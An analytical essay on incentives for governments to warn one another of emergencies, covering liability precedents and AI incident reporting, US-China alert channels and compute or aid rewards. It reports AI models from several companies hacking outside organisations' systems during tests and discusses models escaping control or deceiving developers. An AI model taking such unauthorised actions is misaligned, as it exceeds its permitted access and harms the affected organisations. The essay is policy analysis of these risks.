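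Under a 1972 treaty on damage from space objects, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. The Soviet Union could not have hoped to avoid liability by staying silent, because the United States had been tracking the satellite and had questioned Soviet officials about it earlier that month. When others are certain to trace an accident, full liability should encourage openness, since quick answers can shorten the search and reduce what the launching state owes. But the Soviet government probably cared more about military secrecy than about a few million dollars.

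Canada did not ask for a separate sum for late notice either, though it complained that Moscow's silence had made it harder to limit the harm. Canada also pressed for new rules, and in 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles under which states should give timely warning if a nuclear-powered satellite malfunctions and may fall to Earth.

### Missouri's judgment against China

The US state of Missouri sued China's government, its ruling party and seven other Chinese bodies in April 2020. Three of its four claims concerned the spread of COVID-19, and the fourth accused China of hoarding masks and other protective equipment. An appeals court found that US law on the immunity of foreign states barred the first three. It treated hoarding as commercial activity, because private companies can do it too, and let that claim proceed.

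According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit*, Missouri then based its claim on antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, instead of negligence and similar wrongs. The defendants did not appear, and on 7 March 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment of about $24.5 billion. The judge added $123 million in extra spending on equipment to the $8.04 billion in tax revenue that Missouri had lost or would lose by 2051, then tripled the total, as antitrust law allows.

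The judge also found that China had suppressed information about the virus, but treated this as support for the hoarding. A government that hid an outbreak without cornering the market in masks would probably have kept its immunity, so the judgment is a poor example of liability for silence. The judgment also treated the nine defendants as one, although a 2020 US intelligence report found that local officials had hidden information from Beijing.

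Missouri is unlikely to collect the money. Chinese state property is immune from seizure unless China used it for the hoarding, and the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) suggests that no assets would qualify. In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the defendants, as it must before seizing anything. That month a court in Mississippi awarded more than $25 billion on similar grounds.

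On 31 August 2026, the government of Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment, as reported in The Epoch Times' *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026). Missouri's attorney general replied that the request was too late. In November, a court in Wuhan accepted a defamation countersuit in which the city government and two scientific institutions seek an apology and about 356 billion yuan ($53 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Legal experts cited by the Salina Post (2025) thought the countersuit would make collection even less likely and might expose US assets abroad to retaliation.

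Missouri's lawsuit could affect what China discloses in future, though it cannot explain why China restricted publication about the virus in January 2020, three months before Missouri sued. The Epoch Times, which is strongly hostile to China's government, reports that Missouri's evidence included a Wuhan University professor's statement about a patient in September 2019. A government that sees a scientist's remarks used in a multibillion-dollar lawsuit has a reason to control what other scientists say, even if nobody can collect the money.

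### Is the fear of claims justified?

Governments seldom have to pay much for harm abroad. If a liable state had only a 5% chance of having to pay, liability for all harm would raise the necessary reward in the first example from 30 to 32.5, instead of to 80. Rules that favour reporting would also have less effect, and the 70% discount would lower the necessary reward only to about 27. A better liability rule is therefore of little use unless states expect someone to enforce it.

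Governments avoid accepting liability when they negotiate treaties. The 1986 nuclear notification convention contains no liability clause. A 1992 European convention requiring notice of industrial accidents took effect in 2000, but a 2003 protocol on liability for such accidents has not, because too few states have ratified it. This suggests that governments fear the cost of liability, and that adding it to an agreement on warnings could keep some of them from joining. It is not evidence that they would hide an accident to avoid a claim.

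The UN's response to cholera in Haiti is a clearer example of that fear. UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought the disease there in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. For years the UN refused to accept responsibility. Philip Alston, its special rapporteur on extreme poverty, concluded in 2016 that the refusal owed much to legal advice. He suggested that the United States had pressed the UN to follow a common rule among American lawyers of never accepting responsibility, in case it complicates a later lawsuit. He said the rule made no sense for the UN, because national courts could not hear claims against it. The UN apologised that December. Fear of claims had affected what the UN would admit, even though it had little chance of losing in court. But the dispute was about who had caused the epidemic, and Haiti had announced the outbreak within days.

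There is little direct evidence that liability has kept a government from giving a first warning. Claims seem more likely to make officials guarded in discussing causes and fault, as the wording of the Cosmos settlement suggests. In 1955 the United States likewise paid Japan $2 million, without accepting legal liability, after fallout from a hydrogen bomb test injured Japanese fishermen.

A treaty could reduce the fear of liability by stating that a notification is not an admission of fault and that no court may use it as evidence. Neighbouring states would give up little, since they have rarely collected much compensation and could still prove their case from other records. The protection would have to be limited to the notice itself. Otherwise, a government could keep every damaging document out of court by including it in its first report.

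## AI emergencies: current arrangements for warning other states

In the summer of 2026, several American AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but had not tried to conceal it. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed such an incident. In September, The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google had done the same.

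In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model reached non-public parts of a foreign government's system, Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

These were company statements rather than government notifications. Their publication dates don't show when the companies told the owners of the systems, or whether they told any government before publishing. The incidents also fell well short of an AI emergency. But a developer will often know about a more serious event before its own government does, so a warning to other states may depend on what the developer is required to report to that government.

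### What developers must report at home

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to EU and national authorities without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

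Speed matters less if the law does not count the event as an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the Californian and EU laws mostly require harm to have occurred first. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only event that counts under SB 53 without confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Anthropic's four incidents may therefore have fallen outside SB 53, since the company found no concealment and no injuries are known.

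If developers must report a theft of model weights only once harm is confirmed, the government may learn of it too late to warn anyone. A developer can see that someone has stolen its weights but usually can't see what the thief does with them.

A company's report does not automatically reach another country. California has no duty to inform foreign governments. The AI Act requires national authorities to pass reports of serious incidents to the European Commission, but not to countries outside the EU.

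### Notice between governments

No treaty obliges states in general to warn each other of an AI emergency as such. Existing treaties may apply if the emergency takes a form they cover. If a pathogen designed with an AI model caused an outbreak, the International Health Regulations would require notice of the outbreak. If an AI failure caused a reactor accident, the 1986 nuclear notification convention could apply. An AI system that disrupted banks in several countries would trigger neither. The Corfu Channel judgment supports a broader duty to warn of known dangers, but it concerned mines in a strait, and its application to software is uncertain.

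The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI calls on its parties to exchange information about risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no deadline for sharing information in an emergency and largely excludes national security.

Government AI safety institutes launched an international network in November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The members compare methods and test models together, which could help officials recognise a dangerous failure, but they have no duty to report emergencies to the network.

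In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI research and an annual dialogue for governments to discuss AI policy. Neither handles emergencies. A more practical UN tool for warnings is a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents, which opened in 2024. A state could use it to report an AI system that was attacking foreign networks. Participation is voluntary, and a state that gives a warning receives no money or technical help in return.

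### The US-China channel

The United States and China, the two leading frontier AI states, have agreed to create a dedicated channel for AI incidents, but there is no public sign that it is working. The idea grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and President Xi agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first talks were held in September during trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (cited in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Negotiators proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

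After Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident were covered or what the notices would contain.

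In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks in Shenzhen would cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

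Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. Bessent called this one of the trip's major achievements, but his reported remarks do not mention the incident channel. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

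The announced terms contain no reward for a government that uses the channel, and the wider relationship gives both sides reasons for caution. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who reported that a model had escaped its developer's control might reasonably expect Washington to use the report to justify more restrictions. Those restrictions would add to T, the loss from other states' reaction in the earlier arithmetic.

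### Which incidents would count?

Gomez and colleagues offer one answer to the question the two governments have left open. Their test is for any AI incident, not only those between the United States and China. It has eight criteria, which an official would work through in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the event? If not, the official discards it.
2. Does it fall in an excluded field, such as military use? If so, the official discards it too.
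3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, without waiting for harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and does it reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
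6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate? Severe harm that also meets this condition calls for escalation.
7. Would irreversible damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a flaw affecting other systems or countries? This calls for an alert.

"Escalate" means the incident needs an international response, while "alert" means other countries should receive information or some governments may need support. The third criterion follows the International Health Regulations, which require states to report even one case of smallpox or any of a few other diseases.

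The researchers tried the test on ten real incidents, which it sorted into five to escalate, two to alert and three to discard. The test worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. It was less reliable for harms that build up through many small cases, such as non-consensual deepfakes. One of the discarded incidents concerned military targeting, so the test would not cover the kind of AI use that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

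OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian system shows how much can depend on the phrase "lost control". AI caused the intrusion, which was not military and is not known to have done severe harm. If officials decided that OpenAI had lost control of its model, they would escalate at the third criterion. If they saw the intrusion as a test that went wrong but stayed within limits, they would probably reach the eighth and issue an alert. A government that wanted to avoid attention could choose the second reading, much as a health ministry can assess an outbreak slowly.

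A better threshold also can't help a government that lacks the necessary information. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) points out that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them. Other patterns become visible only when several companies combine their data, which they may be unwilling to do.

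The test offers little inducement. An alert can lead to what Gomez and colleagues call "capacity support", which might help a country with few specialists. But the support depends on the type of incident, not on how quickly the government reported it, and the proposal includes no promise of payment or protection from trade losses for the reporting state. The proposal rests mainly on the assumption that governments want to contain the same dangers.

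### A voluntary channel without concessions

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, was written before the September agreement and relies more openly on shared interest. Its provisional recommendations, from the research organisation the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, are for a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. The channel would carry only technical facts about urgent incidents, such as malfunctions, thefts by criminals and losses of control. Neither side would use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence, and they would handle hostile acts by either state through other channels.

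The US State Department might run the American end of the channel with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests leading models. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with help from the country's internet regulator. Both sides would also use the channel for routine exchanges, so that officials knew it worked before an emergency.

Existing hotlines are poorly suited to warning other states of an AI emergency. Calls on one military line require 48 hours' notice, and Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The people at either end may also lack the expertise to judge an AI failure.

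Karson and Koh treat inducements as a danger. They worry that China would demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, and they want a channel that gives neither side an advantage. As a safeguard, they rely mainly on both governments seeing similar risks, so that each wants the channel for its own sake. They see some evidence of this in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in the US government's increased oversight of advanced models after Anthropic restricted the release of its powerful Mythos model.

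Similar fears could lead both governments to build a channel that neither uses. A voluntary channel has no formal penalty, so S in the earlier inequality is close to zero. If limiting notices to technical facts also reduces K, the harm from revealing secrets, to zero, and T is 100, then a government with no reward reports only if H, its own gain from early notice, is greater than 100 times the chance that nobody would find out. If one country's AI system is disrupting power networks in the other, and the victim has a 90% chance of tracing the source, H must exceed only 10. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that a technical failure could look like an attack. If a quick explanation would avert retaliation, and avoiding that retaliation is worth 20 to the first country, it will send one without any reward.

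If criminals have copied a model's weights and the other government has only a 10% chance of finding out, H must exceed 90 for the government to give warning. If H is still 20, the government keeps quiet unless it is offered a reward of more than 70. Judging by these invented figures, shared interest alone seems to work best for incidents the other side would soon notice anyway. The proposed channel also covers hidden thefts and losses of control, which are much harder cases. Confidential notice would prevent some commercial losses, but the recipient would be the rival from which the government most wants to keep the news.

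Some Chinese commentary favours firmer rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the agreement must not remain a verbal promise. It says the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a government fails to report. Any penalty would depend on someone discovering that failure, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its laboratories freely. The article also calls for China to take a full part in AI governance and for other countries to have more say, but it does not offer warnings in exchange.

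Incentives are more prominent in proposals for AI treaties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and treated incentives as a design element alongside auditing and verification. Their proposed treaty would require close oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of compute and let a network of safety institutes pause development that posed unacceptable risks. As with vaccines under the PIP Framework, the benefits of joining such a treaty would encourage a state to report an accident only if the state had to give prompt notice to receive them.

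## Compute, technical help and compensation as rewards for AI warnings

Researchers have published several plans for sharing AI's benefits between countries, but the best known offer them for joining a safety agreement rather than for reporting an accident. The idea of rewarding the warning itself with computing power, technical help or money is mostly an inference from these plans and from the schemes for outbreaks and disasters.

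### What governments would have to do for the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or part of the profits. The resources include compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The report suggests, among other options, giving these benefits only to countries that take part in international efforts to reduce AI's risks. The reporting requirements it mentions are a check on how recipients use shared resources.

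*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own AI developers, sharing the benefits with other members, and keeping advanced chips from non-members. Members could choose among subsidised models, capacity to run them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would end its access to advanced chips and models. Incident reporting is not one of the three commitments, but if the members' safety standards required it, the threat of expulsion would add to S, the penalty for concealment in the earlier arithmetic.

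*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify how each state regulates its most advanced AI, and that states without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint research body whose members would share the benefits of its work. The unnamed US policy in *Sharing the AI Windfall* is closer to an open trade, since the United States would offer money or monitored access to leading models in exchange for international agreements. Other plans treat wider access mainly as an end in itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would supply AI to countries underserved by the market, and *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines such transfers with limits on the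 spread of dangerous capabilities.

Several of these plans borrow from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains specialists and supplies equipment for nuclear medicine, farming and power. But the agency helps members such as Pakistan that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it gives no extra help to members that report accidents promptly, which weakens the precedent. O'Keefe also acknowledges that some people in developing countries think such programmes have fallen short of their aims.

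Benefits for joining could still indirectly lead to earlier warnings. A state that regulates its developers will probably hear of a failure sooner, and trained officials are more likely to recognise one. But governments may doubt that they will receive the benefits. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

Joining the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose may also give a government more reason not to report a loss of control, because the report might be used as evidence for a pause at its own laboratories.

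### Three states with different reasons to keep quiet

The table applies the earlier reporting inequality to three imagined states. All the figures are invented, in the same arbitrary units as before.

| | Frontier AI state | Host of foreign developers' data centres | State that only suffers the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from others' reaction (T) | 200 | 80 | 10 |
| Chance that others find out anyway (p) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
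| Extra penalty for concealment (S) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of early help at home (H) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of what it must reveal for the reward (K) | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Reward needed | More than 164 | More than 16 | None |

The frontier AI state, whose companies develop the most capable models, fears losing customers and facing new restrictions from its rivals. The accident may have happened inside one laboratory, so the state has a good chance of concealing it. If the state could collect the reward for giving notice without letting investigators in, K would drop out of the threshold, which would fall to 104.

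The host has fewer secrets to protect because the models belong to someone else. Reporting an accident might drive away investors, but silence is riskier when the developer and its government may also know what happened. The host's officials may know the least, because a data centre's operator can see how much electricity a customer uses but often not what the customer's model is doing.

In the third state, an AI system run from abroad has disrupted hospitals or power companies. The government gains 43 by reporting even without a reward, because it wants help. But it may not know that AI caused the disruption, and specialists would help it more than a bonus would.

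A uniform reward of 20 would persuade the host to warn, but it would not change the frontier AI state's decision, and the third state would receive it for a warning it would have given anyway.

### Chip exports with security conditions

Governments already trade access to compute for promises about security. The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. Since October 2024, data centres in some countries have been able to qualify in advance to receive these chips by meeting strict standards of physical and computer security. American exporters can then ship to them without a licence for each shipment, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains.

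The Biden administration tried to extend this bargain to most of the world in January 2025. Under its AI Diffusion Rule, countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures would have had access to leading American models and large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the rule's replacement should still use chips as leverage in deals with countries that have not sided with either the United States or China.

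In November 2025 the US government allowed two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that officials would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute has urged Washington to publish the requirements. The requirements probably cover where the chips are and who uses them, but the department could add a duty to report AI incidents.

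The Emirates obtained much better terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced AI chips without a licence, along with listed American companies and two Emirati ones. The two Emirati companies must become American by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Other firms can seek approval, which depends partly on how well they have complied with export rules. The Commerce Department justified the change by the country's military partnership with the United States and its efforts to stop sensitive goods from reaching others, and did not mention warnings of AI accidents. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return. The Emirates would have given up little by promising to report AI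 incidents at that point.

Other countries that host data centres now have more reason to bargain. From 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is a qualifying American company. The US government could add a notification requirement to those licences, though nobody has announced such a plan.

The same rule also gives some hosts a new reason not to warn others. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If a Chinese customer's model ran out of control in an unlicensed data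 centre, the host would expose the licensing breach by giving a warning.

A promise of chips also depends on American policy staying the same. Since January 2025, the United States has issued a worldwide rule, declined to enforce it, relaxed controls on one host and tightened them on five other countries. If the host in the table thought it had only a 50% chance of receiving compute worth 20, the promise would be worth 10, less than the 16 the host needs.

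### Would China want chips as a reward?

China is short of compute, so chips might appeal to it as an inducement. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of its cooling equipment that it has the capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 14 times as much. By the paper's figures, a recent Nvidia chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The 35,000 chips that each Gulf company may buy would therefore match about 87,500 H100s, slightly more than the estimate for Horinger.

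China's domestic chip production will not close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

Washington allows some sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review them. The conditions published in the Federal Register include that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and that buyers must prevent unauthorised remote use. Opponents want fewer sales. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

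Beijing may not accept the reward either. Tom's Hardware reports that US regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200 chips inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A company that obeyed both instructions would have little use for the chips. China's government also wants to build its own chip industry, and accepting American chips as a reward for an accident would be humiliating.

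Compute rewards would also be expensive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that Chinese site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a reward equal to 10,000 H100s would cost $790 million and add about 12% to the capacity of that one site. It might still be too small to outweigh the commercial and strategic losses from reporting.

Compute also would not work as a reward if the accident happened in an American laboratory, because China would have no chips to offer that the United States wanted. An arrangement that rewarded only one side would conflict with the even-handed channel that Karson and Koh recommend.

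### More compute after a loss of control

Rewarding a state with compute just after it has lost control of an AI system could make the emergency worse. Its safeguards have failed, and if copies of the system are still spreading through its networks, the new machines would give them more places to run. Even if no copies are spreading, the developer could use the compute to train a more capable model before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

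Access to a foreign data centre would be a safer reward than chips. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can adjust or withdraw cloud access, and could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Cloud access also addresses O'Keefe's worry that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. The provider could at first provide compute only for investigating the accident and keeping essential services running, and release the rest after outside experts confirmed that the system was contained.

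These limits make the reward less attractive. A government that must wait for experts to certify containment may doubt that it will ever receive the full amount, and a provider that classifies the government's work learns something about the government's plans. China probably wouldn't let an American company do this, and American export rules already restrict Chinese companies' access to compute.

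The case for offering compute is strongest when the host country is friendly, depends on imported chips and has no frontier developers of its own. Such a country values future shipments, a supplier can withhold them, and one more data centre there would not change the balance between rivals.

### What helpers could do and what they would see

Technical help can be more useful than compute in the first days of an emergency, but it may expose more information. The table's entries are inferences about what governments could offer, because the proposals above deal more with regular cooperation than with emergencies.

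| Help | Purpose | What the helpers might see |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic analysis | Find out what the system did and whether copies remain | Activity logs, model weights, training methods |
| Security patches | Close the weaknesses it used | Flaws in government and company networks |
| Threat data | Recognise the same system or attack elsewhere | Very little, if the data go only to the state that reported |
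| Model testing | Find out whether the model would do the same again | Dangerous capabilities, possibly military uses |
| Spare computing capacity | Keep hospitals or banks running during a shutdown | Customers' data and which services depend on AI |

Threat data are the easiest of these rewards for a rival to accept. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit. A country could similarly send a list of the internet addresses and software flaws that a runaway AI system was using. The giver takes a risk too, because the list may reveal what its intelligence agencies can detect.

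Forensic work is harder to separate from espionage. Model weights are a developer's most valuable secret, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Investigators could avoid handling the weights by writing tests for the owner to run on its own machines and examining only the answers. But an owner that wanted to hide something could run the tests on a different model. A team from a country without frontier developers might be more welcome than one from a rival, though it would have fewer people who knew how such models work. A government would probably refuse any outside inspection of a military system.

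*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between governments' AI safety institutes, argues that sharing test methods builds trust and technical capacity, and spares companies from conflicting demands. These are reasons for routine exchanges, not rewards for a warning, but officials who had already used the same tests could begin work sooner in an emergency.

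Help has a clear advantage over money because it is worth little to a government that has no emergency. In the table of three states, help that raised H by 20 would lower the host's threshold from 16 to −4, so the host would report without any other reward, but the frontier AI state would still need 144. Outsiders have less to offer that state because its own developers know the failed model better than any foreign team.

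The foreign developer may be best placed to help the host, because it has the model weights and the engineers. A host could therefore require emergency help as a condition of letting the developer build or rent a data centre in the country, which would be quicker to arrange than a treaty. But the developer's interests would not always match the host's, since a full investigation might show that the developer was at fault.

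### Paying for a shutdown

To stop a dangerous system, a government may have to close a data centre that many customers share. Compensation could make the government more willing to close it and to tell others why. The rules suggested here are inferred from schemes for livestock and outbreaks, because the AI proposals described above focus on sharing technology and profits.

If the buildings and equipment at the Horinger data centre lasted five years on average, each idle day would waste about $3.5 million of the $6.4 billion investment, and a ten-day shutdown would waste about $35 million. This rough estimate excludes losses to businesses that depend on the data centre, which could be larger.

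The developer should pay if its model caused the shutdown, but finding the cause may take weeks. A fund could pay the data centre first and recover the money later. A levy on AI companies might finance the fund, much as vaccine makers help to finance WHO's flu network. If the industry's revenue were $200 billion a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough to cover 57 idle days at a site as expensive as Horinger.

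The owner of a data centre with few customers might welcome a paid shutdown. The fund should therefore base payments on recent use and cover less than the full loss. It should also pay nothing for days before the notification, so that if a government closed a site without reporting it, the owner would receive no compensation.

Harm to third parties raises different problems. A foreign hospital might lose a system it uses to read scans, or an escaped model might damage its records. The developer could pay first, with an industry fund covering any shortfall, as with other industrial accidents. Keeping the notice from being used as evidence in court would be harder here, because most claims over AI would probably be against companies. A government can't protect its developers in another country's courts, so the other parties to the agreement would have to change their own laws.

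Compensation suits the host well because much of what it could lose is rent, tax revenue and customers. If a fund reliably covered half of the host's T of 80, its threshold would fall from 16 to 0. But money is a poor substitute for what a frontier AI state fears losing. A company that stops work for two months may lose its lead to a competitor, and its government may lose a military advantage. Voters may also object to paying some of the world's richest companies for an accident those companies caused.

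### Staged incidents

A villager needed a patient with smallpox to fake a case, but an AI developer can fake an incident by letting a model attack a test network and presenting the test as a real escape. The same company may own the model, the network and the logs. An investigator would have to prove that somebody intended the failure, but engineers also set up such tests for legitimate research.

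Suppose staging an incident costs $100,000, the reward is $20 million, and investigators expose half of all fakes. Without a penalty, a fake earns $9.9 million on average. The penalty for an exposed fake would have to exceed $19.8 million to make faking unprofitable. If investigators exposed nine fakes in ten, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough. This hypothetical example shows why a scheme that cannot investigate well should not offer large sums.

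Whoever provides the rewards could require evidence that the reporting state does not control, such as a foreign victim's logs or a cloud provider's records. This would stop many frauds, but it would also exclude reports of a stolen model that nobody has used yet or a system that its developer caught just before it escaped. These reports are the most valuable because other states are least likely to discover such incidents themselves.

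Even honest reports are hard to grade. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. That standard would exclude trivial reports, but whether a warning meets it would depend largely on how an official judges harm that has not happened yet. If payment rises with severity, a government has a reason to exaggerate. If every incident earns the same sum, it may report one faulty model as ten separate incidents, unless the payer counts all failures with the same cause as one incident.

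A government could also stage an emergency to learn what its rivals know. A request for threat data might reveal which attacks another country can detect, and a request for forensic help would show how its experts work. Helpers could limit what they reveal by sending only what the reported incident requires, but they might then withhold something useful in a real emergency.

### Speed, proof or the threat of losing benefits

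A payment that shrinks with each day of delay, like the one suggested for outbreaks, would reward speed, which other states want most because a warning is worth more before a system has spread. But it is even harder to establish when the delay began for an AI failure than for an outbreak. Engineers may notice odd behaviour for weeks before one of them realises that it is dangerous. If the delay is counted from the developer's formal report to its government, officials may quietly ask the developer to hold the report back. Large rewards for speed would also encourage false alarms.

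Paying only for verified reports protects the donor and discourages staged incidents, but it disadvantages the governments that most need persuading. Verification takes time and may require access to logs or models, which raises K, so a secretive state receives its money last and gives up the most to get it. Paying part of the sum when a government gives notice, as an emergency fund could, would reduce this problem but not solve it.

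The remaining option is to give states a lasting benefit, such as access to chips, and withdraw it from any state that conceals an incident. No state would gain by staging an accident, because accidents would earn nothing. If states could keep the benefit just by giving notice, K would drop out and the host in the example would need a reward of only 6. The host has a 60% chance of exposure if it conceals an incident, so the threat of losing a benefit worth more than 10 would have the same effect. The frontier AI state, with a 30% chance of exposure, would have to risk losing a benefit worth about 347. It already makes or buys most of what it needs, so other states may have nothing that valuable to withdraw.

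Such threats can also go wrong. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. If Washington did this to a host over unrelated disputes, the threat would lose force, as it does with health aid. A host might also lose its chips for failing to report something that only the foreign developer knew. The supplier should therefore have to show that the host's officials knew about the incident.

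For the host, the most useful reward looks to be a supply of chips that depends on prompt notice, combined with technical help and cover for shutdown losses. For the frontier AI state, changing T or p would do more than any reward discussed here. If its rivals promised not to use a notification as grounds for new export controls, and this halved T to 100, the threshold for giving notice alone would fall from 104 to 34. If T stayed at 200 but better monitoring raised the chance of exposure to 80%, the threshold would be −6. The promise would require no chips or money, but the United States and China would each have to believe that the other would keep it after learning of a serious weakness.
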